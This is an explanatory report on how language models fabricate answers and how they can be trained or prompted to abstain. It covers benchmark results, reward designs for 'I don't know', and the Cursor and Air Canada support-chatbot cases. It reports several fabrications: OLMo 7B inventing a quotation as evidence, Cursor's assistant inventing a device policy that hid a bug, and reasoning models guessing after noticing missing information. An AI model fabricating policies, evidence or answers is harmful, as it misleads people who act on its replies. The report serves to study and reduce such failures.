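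When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the 40 models tested scored above 0. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44 points, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 one point behind.

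In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67 points. Fable 5.2 at lower reasoning settings also takes second and third place, with 65 and 64 points, so neither Google's Gemini 4 nor OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a listed score above 64.

The table compares three models that each had the highest accuracy at a different time. The first, GPT-5.5, ranked only third by net score in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded scores.

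| Model | Date | Net score | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 20 | 57 | 37 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 43 | 67 | 24 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026, new questions | 67 | 79 | 12 | 57 |

The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which is how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a correct answer. Fable 5.2 still does so in more than half of those cases. Most of its gain over Fable 5.1 comes from knowing more. If its hallucination rate had stayed at 73%, it would have answered about 15% of the questions wrongly and scored about 64. This comparison is approximate because the questions changed.

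Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the current list, at 4% each. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0, so a low rate alone doesn't make a model the most useful. Neither version has a net score above 64, so each can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. But each gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable.

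The choice between them therefore depends on how much harm an error does. If each error carried a penalty of 9 and its answers stayed the same, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, below the 0 that a model would score by always abstaining. Either version of Gemini 4 would score above 0 if it answered at least 30% of the questions correctly. GPT-5-mini's behaviour on SimpleQA suggests that Fable might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

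Developers' figures also show fewer errors overall, though newer models do not always abstain more. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 12.2%. This rate isn't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, because hallucination rates depend on the questions and on which replies count towards the total. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without documents. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, so it would rank higher by accuracy, but its net score was slightly lower.

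## AbstentionBench, and training models to abstain

Kalai and colleagues argued that scoring rules teach models to guess, but they did not train any models under different rules. Other researchers have since done so, and several measured the results with AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025.

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that models should abstain from answering, mixed with answerable ones. Most of the datasets already existed, but Kirichenko and colleagues made three from mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. They distinguish six reasons to abstain.

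| Reason | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale information | What is the current audience score of a television series? |
| Subjective question | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Underspecified context | What does the university hold every February? (The passage lists events in January, May and summer.) |
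| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? |

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply is an abstention. Caveats, requests for clarification and partial answers also count as abstentions. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. Its prompt includes whether the question calls for abstention, which could influence its decisions in borderline cases.

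The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average of the 20 models, at 71%. Size made little difference. The 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 scored 66%, 64% and 68%. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was close to 100% on most datasets, so the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

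### Questions about passages

Each item in AbstentionBench is a single prompt, sometimes with a text, so no question depends on the answer to an earlier one. Three of its datasets, SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER (which asks about full computer science papers), closely resemble the passage-based tests in earlier sections. Kirichenko and colleagues chart the scores on these three but do not print the numbers. They report that Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 69% of the questions in the underspecified context group, which includes all three datasets as well as other material, such as medical cases with the patient's details removed.

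In one failure from this group, the model OLMo 7B fabricated evidence as well as an answer. The whole text was "The college counselor was giving advice to Betty and James", and the question was which of them wanted to major in science or technology. The model named Betty and supported this with an invented sentence about her interest in computer science, which it presented as a quotation from the text.

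Ordinary training after pretraining may contribute to such failures. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models published at successive stages of training. Training on example replies and human preferences generally improved abstention, but worsened it on questions with underspecified context. The researchers suggest that the training examples contained too few such questions.

### The effect of reasoning training

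To test whether training models to reason step by step makes them notice missing information more often, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Abstention recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1, made from it | 80 | 43 |

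Recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24. The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models answered more questions correctly overall. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of mathematics problems.

The models often identified the problem in their reasoning traces. One question asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, without giving the ladder's length or any other speed. s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, tried several lengths common in textbooks, and worked backwards from the multiple-choice options. It then chose an option without a caveat. Li and Gu (2026) found in *AbstentionOPSD* that the reasoning model Qwen3-4B still fabricated an answer more than 40% of the time when it had explicitly identified a missing premise.

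R1 Distill and s1.1 learned mainly by imitating reasoning written by another model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for its own attempts. Tülu 3 offers a more direct test, because its final stage used reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following. During that stage, average recall fell from 53% to 51% in the 8B version and from 67% to 66% in the 70B version, which are small losses compared with the drop of 24 points.

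Other studies have also found that reasoning models are worse at abstaining. Liu and colleagues, who showed that reasoning models register unsolvable problems internally, cite a 2025 paper by Song, Shi and Zhao with this result. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of reasoning and chat models. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining relative to their ability to answer, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

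More recent models can also fail badly on related tests, and how often they abstain can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. A second paper titled *Knowing When Not to Answer*, about questions with images, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. With a standard instruction that allowed abstention, GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of unanswerable questions and Claude on 1.2%. A more forceful instruction raised these rates to 37.2% and 41.7%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 61.8% for GPT-5 and by only one point for Claude.

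### How the reward teaches a model to guess

A common form of reinforcement learning has a model attempt the same problem several times, then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem ten times, giving one correct answer, five wrong ones and four abstentions. The table compares a reward given only for correct answers with one that also gives 0.4 for abstaining.

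| Reply | Number of replies | Reward, correct answers only | Difference from average (0.10) | Reward, with credit for abstaining | Difference from average (0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +0.74 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.26 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.4 | +0.14 |

Under the first rule, the differences for the six answers add up to 0.90 − 5 × 0.10 = +0.40, and those for the four abstentions add up to −0.40. Training therefore makes the model answer more often, although five of its six answers were wrong. Under the second rule, the totals are −0.56 for answering and +0.56 for abstaining, so the model learns to abstain on this problem.

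A question with no correct answer would not prevent this under the first rule. Every reply to it would score 0, so none would be above average and the model would learn nothing from it. The model would still have the habit of answering that it learned on solvable problems.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward like the second one: 1 for a correct answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. c acts as a confidence threshold, because abstaining earns more on average when the chance of being right is below c.

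Standard reinforcement learning often failed with this reward. In one experiment, a small neural network could try to reach the end of a maze or retreat to a safe square. With c = 0.1, it stopped retreating and often crashed. At every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards, it soon retreated every time. A small language model trained on mathematics with c = 0.4 learned to abstain on every problem.

Arora and colleagues traced this to the size of the training updates, which shrink as one outcome becomes almost certain. A model that abstains 99.9% of the time hardly ever produces a correct answer from which it could learn to answer again. Their method, GracefulRL, therefore replaces the average reward with

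(1 − c) × log P(correct) + c × log(1 − P(wrong)).

The first logarithm falls without bound as the probability of a correct answer approaches 0, which strongly pushes the model away from always abstaining.

This protection also permits some guessing. Suppose each attempt at a question has a probability q of success, and the model attempts it with probability a. Then P(correct) = aq and P(wrong) = a(1 − q). Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best rate of attempts:

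a = (1 − c) / (1 − q), up to a maximum of 1.

If q is at least c, the model should always answer, as under the simple reward. But with c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, it should still attempt the question 0.2/0.9 ≈ 22% of the time, whereas under the simple reward it should always abstain. If no attempt succeeds during training, only the second part of the formula has any effect, and it favours abstention.

GracefulRL trains one model to use five levels of caution. Each prompt includes an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model is not confident, and ends with one of five sentences about risk.

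| Reward for abstaining (c) | What the sentence tells the model to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Answer every time, however doubtful the answer seems |
| 0.2 | Take an optimistic view, but remember that errors are possible |
| 0.4 | Weigh both options, with a slight preference for answering |
| 0.6 | Take some care, and check the method before giving an answer |
| 0.8 | Take considerable care, and do not guess |

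The value of c never appears in the prompt. The model learns how cautious to be for each sentence from the rewards paired with it. Kalai and colleagues instead propose giving the model an explicit threshold and penalty.

On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the least cautious version answered everything, it got about 21% right. The cautious version would then have answered about 18% correctly and 9% wrongly, and abstained on 73%. This is strong evidence that changing the reward can greatly reduce guessing, at least on mathematics.

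### Results on 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts

Arora and colleagues then tested the model on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 3,678 (44.7%) called for abstention. The model had been trained on mathematics problems with definite answers, so it had practised recognising the limits of its ability, but not recognising when information was missing. Its average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, scored 0.590.

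The improvement suggests that some of the caution carried over, but F1 can be high even if a model often abstains when it should answer. If all prompts counted equally, a program that always abstained would have a precision of 0.447 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.447 × 1 / 1.447 ≈ 0.62, above the chat model's score and not far below GracefulRL's. The published scores are averages across datasets, so the comparison is approximate.

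The text gives no separate rate of over-abstention, and very different rates are compatible with an F1 of 0.677 on these prompts:

- If the model abstained on 60% of the questions that called for it, it also abstained on about 14% of the answerable ones.
- If it abstained on 90% of the questions that called for it, it also abstained on about 61% of the answerable ones.

Some of that over-abstention may be sensible, because the benchmark counts "I don't know" as an error on any answerable question, even one too hard for the model. Arora and colleagues point out that their training encourages abstention in such cases.

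The comparison with the chat model is also uneven, because the researchers detected GracefulRL's abstentions by looking for the exact phrase "I don't know" but used AbstentionBench's broader judge for the chat model. The results varied between datasets.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues observe that models often notice missing information early but keep reasoning. In their tests, models needed at most about a quarter of the reasoning trace to identify the gap, yet their traces tended to be longer when the question was unanswerable. In an experiment with 83 participants, people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

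Their reward, called SURE, penalises reasoning that continues after the model first mentions a gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Here n is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a trace first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and ends in an appropriate abstention. The reward is 1 − 0.5 × 2/12 ≈ 0.92 if the trace has 12 sentences, and 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 ≈ 0.63 if it has 40.

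A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention of the gap, since this increases k. In practice, the models shortened their traces and mentioned the gap at about the same point or earlier.

The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared SURE with two simpler rewards, one based only on accuracy and one that also penalized length. The table gives average trace lengths in tokens.

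| Reward | Trace length, unanswerable | Trace length, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

Training with SURE improved abstention by 14.7% on average. But the accuracy-only reward also improved abstention substantially, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and abstaining on them counted as correct. So rewarding accuracy does not have to encourage guessing if the training data include unanswerable questions and abstaining on them is rewarded. SURE's clearest advantage is that it shortens reasoning with less loss of accuracy than a plain length penalty causes.

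Tsvilodub and colleagues used different questions for training and testing, but drew both sets from the same two benchmarks. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect familiarity with the types of question. They also excluded prompts longer than 2,048 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about long documents.

### Training on one example

Li and Gu's method, AbstentionOPSD, trains a model without rewards, using a single problem about a payphone call. The call lasts 36 minutes, and the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem does not give the initial rate.

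1. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the problem with an instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it is not.
2. Another copy, the student, receives only the problem and writes 32 attempts.
3. At each token of an attempt, a program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The process runs for ten updates.

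The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the disagreement between student and teacher. It is Σ P(student) × log(P(student)/P(teacher)), summed over the possible next tokens. If the student gives a probability of 0.7 to a token that begins an assumption and 0.3 to one that begins an abstention, while the teacher gives 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.7 × log 3.5 + 0.3 × log 0.375 ≈ 0.58. It would be 0 if they gave the same probabilities.

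Li and Gu tested the result on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the over-abstention rate.

| Model and method | All questions correct | Answerable correct | Unanswerable, abstained | Answerable, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 66.9 | 90.6 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| With the teacher's instruction | 81.9 | 90.3 | 74.8 | 0.6 |
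| Trained on 1,120 problems | 82.8 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 0.9 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.6 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 67.7 | 84.7 | 53.5 | 0.3 |
| With the teacher's instruction | 75.5 | 82.6 | 69.6 | 0.6 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 73.1 | 83.8 | 64.1 | 0.3 |

Training on the single problem raised the 4B model's abstention on unanswerable questions by 39 points, with little over-abstention. An 8B model improved similarly. The 1.7B model did worse after the training than with a simple instruction.

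As a control, Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained the 4B model on the now solvable problem. Its overall accuracy was 66.1%, no better than before training, so the earlier improvement depended on the information being missing. This also fits the idea that models already detect many gaps and mainly need to act on them.

But the choice of example matters. Training on six other unanswerable problems gave overall accuracies from 66.7% to 83.9%, all below the 86.6% for the payphone problem. Li and Gu propose choosing examples by the initial disagreement between student and teacher, but the payphone problem ranked only 541st of 599 by that measure. The two highest-ranked problems averaged 83.2%, only slightly above the 81.9% the instruction achieved without training. The headline result may therefore be partly due to an unusually good example.

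### Models that can search

A model could look for missing information instead of abstaining. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. Half of their 1,188 questions were answerable and half were not, and the two sets were similar in wording and length. The table gives averages in percent. The last row is averaged from the nine models' individual scores, because the paper's printed average without search, 54.7, does not match them.

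| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5 | 68.8 |
| Abstention, answer unknown | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| Abstention, false premise | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Abstention, underspecified | 27.7 | 22.0 |
| Abstention, all unanswerable questions | 53.6 | 47.7 |

Search improved answers but reduced abstention. The small model Hermes3-3B fell from 60.8% to 27.5% on abstention. The other eight models lost only 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. For most models, the gain on answerable questions was much larger than the loss in abstention.

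When Xie and colleagues allowed OpenAI's o4-mini up to 19 rounds of search, its answers stopped improving after about seven, while it kept getting worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. This is because searching cannot reveal what a user means. For "What is the capital of Georgia?", for example, it will find capitals for both the country and the American state, but not which one the user is asking about. Abstention improved when the search results included evidence that a question had no answer. In conversations, unnecessary searching increased from turn to turn.

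*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, found a similar conflict when it varied the search method. With a simple keyword search, Cohere's Command A model abstained on 77.3% of unanswerable questions and answered 64.8% of answerable questions accurately. With a more elaborate search that rewrote the query and reordered the results, it abstained on 67.0% and answered 71.2% accurately. Better search results seem to make the model more likely to answer, even when they do not contain the answer.

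### From benchmark questions to conversations about documents

Some of the gains probably carry over to conversations about documents. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised abstention scores on a benchmark that includes passages, and training on one payphone problem improved abstention in history and science. A model that has learned to act on signs of missing information could do the same when the information is missing from a passage. The size of the effect is uncertain because these tests used standalone prompts.

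Surrounding text can make abstention harder. Questions in *DeclineCraft* begin with a short scenario about a player. Removing the scenarios raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, and all ten models improved. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search had retrieved a passage used to write the scenario. That passage was relevant to the player's situation but not to the question. Earlier turns of a conversation could mislead a search in the same way.

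Models can also learn to recognize unanswerable questions by their wording instead of checking the evidence. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes models trained to decide when to abstain from questions about images of their surroundings. Their scores barely changed when the researchers replaced the images with random ones or removed them. In a conversation about Harrow Point, such a model might always abstain when asked for a person's age, even if the passage gives it.

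Training on real use can avoid some of these problems. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained parts of a live Shopify assistant on merchants' requests, including 1,086 examples where it should have abstained and explained why. The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. This is evidence that abstention training can help a deployed product, but the assistant mostly turned requests into database queries rather than answering from documents, and the score combines abstention with ordinary performance.

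ChatQA's training on documents with deleted answers is closer to the task, but it taught abstention through similar conversations about documents, so it does not show whether training on standalone questions transfers to such conversations. A direct test would train two versions of one model on the same standalone questions, giving only one version credit for appropriate abstention. People who could not see the documents would then question both versions, and each version's own replies would stay in the conversation history.

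Some of the documents would contain the requested facts, and others would be identical except that those facts were deleted. Researchers could measure how often each version of the model fabricated an answer, how often it over-abstained, and whether restoring a deleted sentence changed its reply. They would also need to check whether the fabricated answers were false or merely unsupported, since only a fall in false answers would show that users were receiving less misinformation.

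## Support chatbots that invented policies, and the rules developers set

Customers who ask a support chatbot about a fault or a rule often act on the reply without checking it. In two well-known cases, a software company's chatbot and an airline's chatbot each described a policy that the company did not have, though only the software company's case was clearly a failure to abstain.

### The Cursor logouts

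Cursor is a program for writing code with AI, made by Anysphere. In April 2025, some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users who contacted support got an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email gave the rule as "one device per subscription" and described it as a core security feature. Anysphere had no such policy, and Sam was an AI system.

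After a user described the exchange on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, others reported cancelling their subscriptions. According to freeCodeCamp, several users had apparently received the same rule. If so, a detector that looks for variation between repeated answers would probably have missed the error.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that people could use Cursor on several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes the news site The Register, gives the rest of the company's account. Anysphere had recently changed how it secured sessions, and Truell was investigating whether the change had caused the logouts. The cause appears to have been a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the order in which operations finish. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections.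 Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labeling support emails written by AI.

The question "Why am I being logged out?" was almost certainly unanswerable when the assistant received it. Truell was still looking for the cause after the complaint became public, so the company's documents probably did not contain it. Some users were closer to the truth than the assistant. In the forum thread *Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, one user saw more than ten sessions appear after a single login, and another found that the problem disappeared with an older version of the program.

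It is less clear whether the invented rule had any basis. In the Cursor forum thread *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, v-machine asked about switching between machines. Two replies said an account could be used on several computers but advised against using it on more than one at a time, and one warned that the system might flag simultaneous use as misuse. If the assistant had posts like these among its documents, it distorted real advice, which Maynez and colleagues would call an intrinsic hallucination. It made the rule up entirely if it had nothing on the subject. Anysphere does not appear to have published what the assistant could read. The rule was false in either case, since even the stricter forum replies allowed two or three computers per account.

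The false explanation could also have hidden the bug, because a customer who believes that a logout is a security feature has no reason to report it. Something similar happened in another forum thread, *Auto logout frequently*. Users there first described the logouts as a problem they hoped the company would fix. After someone replied that they shouldn't use Cursor on several devices at once, many later posts complained about an unreasonable restriction and asked the company to reconsider its policy.

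### What an abstaining reply would have contained

A bare "I don't know" would have avoided the false policy but given the customer nothing to do next. A better reply would have been:

> "I can't find an explanation for these logouts in our documentation, and I don't know whether they are intended. You can check the active sessions in your settings to see whether one login has created several. I'm an automated assistant. Would you like me to send your report to an engineer?"

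In the first sentence, the assistant limits its claim to what it searched. This leaves open whether a device limit exists, because the lack of a policy in the documents is only weak evidence that the company has none. Truell could deny the limit existed because he helped run the company.

The suggestion to check the settings was realistic, since Cursor already had a page that listed active sessions. It would also have helped the company, because a report of ten sessions from one login is much more useful to an engineer than a complaint about logouts. The assistant should offer to forward the report only if it can, because otherwise it would be inventing an action instead of a policy.

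### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

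The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's site. According to that page, the policy did not apply to requests made after travel. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but didn't get it. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and told Moffatt the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

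The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care and had negligently given them false or misleading information, and that they had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

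Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page of its website, which the chatbot's answer linked to. Rivers rejected this because the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

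| | Cursor | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer wanted to know | Why they were being logged out | How bereavement fares worked |
| Was the answer in the company's published text? | Almost certainly not | Yes, on the linked page |
| What the reply did | Invented a rule to explain a bug | Contradicted the published rule |
| Best reply | Abstain, with a next step | State the rule correctly |

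The website answered Moffatt's question, so a reply of "I don't know" would have been over-abstention, and a system that abstains when information is missing would have had no reason to give it. That reply would still have done less harm than the wrong answer, especially with the link. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada representative the same day to ask about the size of the discount, and after such a reply might well have asked about the deadline too.

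Training a chatbot to abstain would help with only some of the possible causes. If the chatbot wrote the rule from memory without consulting the page, requiring it to find support for each answer could have prevented the error. If it worked from an outdated document, that document would have fully supported the answer, and the answer would have passed the check. The company could fix that problem by keeping one current version of the policy or comparing its documents with one another.

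Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Goldman's article lists the case as an example of a hallucinating chatbot, but the conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The airline's promise to update the wording would also fit a reply that an employee had written in advance. The case is therefore weak evidence about how language models make mistakes, though it is good evidence about who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes.

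### Correct sources and invented details

Current language models often make the same kind of error, citing a suitable source for a claim the source does not support. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured this in three-turn conversations. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming.

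1. The model under test answers an opening question. Except in programming, where it is less likely to have sources to cite, it must cite sources for its factual claims in the text.
2. A second language model, playing the user, reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. The model under test answers it with the whole conversation in view.
3. The same step produces a third turn.
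4. A judging program extracts individual claims from the answers, searches the web for the cited sources and reads them in full where necessary, including PDF files.

The program counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist, does not match the citation, or does not fully support the claim. It does not count expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and sampled up to five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject and model. In programming, they judged each answer as a whole by whether it used packages, functions or installation commands that do not exist.

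The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims or, for programming, the percentage of answers that contain a hallucination. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
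| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |

The benchmark measures whether statements are supported, so these are not rates of false statements. The questions are also deliberately hard, and the citation requirement forces a model to state details that it could otherwise leave out.

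Web search mostly eliminated nonexistent or wrongly identified sources. On the research questions, it reduced these failures from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. The researchers attribute part of the problem to PDF files, which the models could not open directly from the links they found. When this happens, a model should report that it found the paper but could not read it.

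The judging program is fairly reliable. On more than 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with the consensus of two human judges on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source was correct and 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The two humans agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support.

### Fabricated answers in later turns

An invented policy can also affect the rest of the conversation. Suppose a Cursor user had accepted the rule of one device per subscription and asked, "How much does a second device cost?" Cursor had no such charge, but the rule already in the conversation implied one. The assistant could then have invented a price consistent with its earlier reply or advised the user to buy a second subscription.

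Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinated more in later turns when answering questions on law, research and medicine. They argue that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, and as evidence they counted how many wrong references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. The table gives the counts for the research questions.

| Model | Wrong references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share repeated (%) |
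|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 331 | 21 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 433 | 16 | 3.7 |

Across the seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references (about 7%) reappeared in later turns, so most errors in those turns must have been new. GPT-5.2, for example, repeated 34 wrong references. It hallucinated in 79.4% of its claims about research, so the up to 1,000 claims sampled from its second and third turns would have included several hundred hallucinations. An early error can also spread without its reference, as the invented price for a second device would, but these counts don't measure that.

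The rise may also have occurred because the model that played the user had instructions to ask specific questions. Such questions about law or research require details that a model is less likely to have learned. The programming conversations also became more specific, but their hallucination rate fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that a request to fix one function gives a model less opportunity to invent things than a request to build a whole program.

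To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to replace a model's wrong answers with correct ones and ask the same follow-up questions. The *KnowMT-Bench* experiments with corrected replies and planted errors came closer to this. Together, the *KnowMT-Bench* and HalluHard results make it likely that invented answers cause some later errors, but they do not show how many.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions, some about invented items and others about obscure real ones. One question was about who wrote a nonexistent paper, and another was about the identifier of a real paper with six citations. The models abstained more often on the invented items. The researchers suggest that real but obscure items leave some trace in the training text, which makes models more likely to guess. Questions to support chatbots may resemble the questions about obscure items, because customers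 usually ask about real products whose details are not widely known.

In the same test, GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's model abstained less. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning models abstain less therefore does not hold for every model.

### How people respond when a system admits ignorance

A company may worry that customers will trust an assistant less if it admits that it doesn't know. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues, supports this worry. In its experiment, 404 participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. But their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they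 relied less on the search engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some of them. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

Lower trust was partly an improvement, because the participants had been trusting wrong answers. The system still answered each time, so the study tested hedging rather than full abstention.

In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, also from 2024, Joel Wester and colleagues compared several ways of refusing a request. In one experiment the system lacked the ability to help, and in another its rules forbade it. Participants found a brief denial without a reason the most frustrating, and rated it lower for usefulness and appropriateness. They generally liked replies that redirected them to something else the system could do. These results favour offering a next step when abstaining, although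 refusing a task is not quite the same as reporting that a document lacks an answer.

User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an assistant was right not to answer, as the unreliable ratings in Li and colleagues' live conversations showed. A company that tuned its assistant to customer ratings could therefore reward it for inventing policies, at least until customers discovered that the policies were invented.

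Unhelpful replies also drive customers away. Melanie Warrick, a co-founder of a healthcare AI startup, told Goldman that Cursor's support had repeatedly answered a recurring error with the same canned response, probably written by AI. The response did not resolve the problem, and she stopped using the product. An assistant that replied "I can't find this in our documentation" to every question would also lose customers, even though it would never invent a policy.

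How often a support assistant should abstain depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that passing a question to an employee costs H and a wrong answer costs E. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, a direct answer costs (1 − p)E on average. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p)E < H, and therefore when

p > 1 − H/E.

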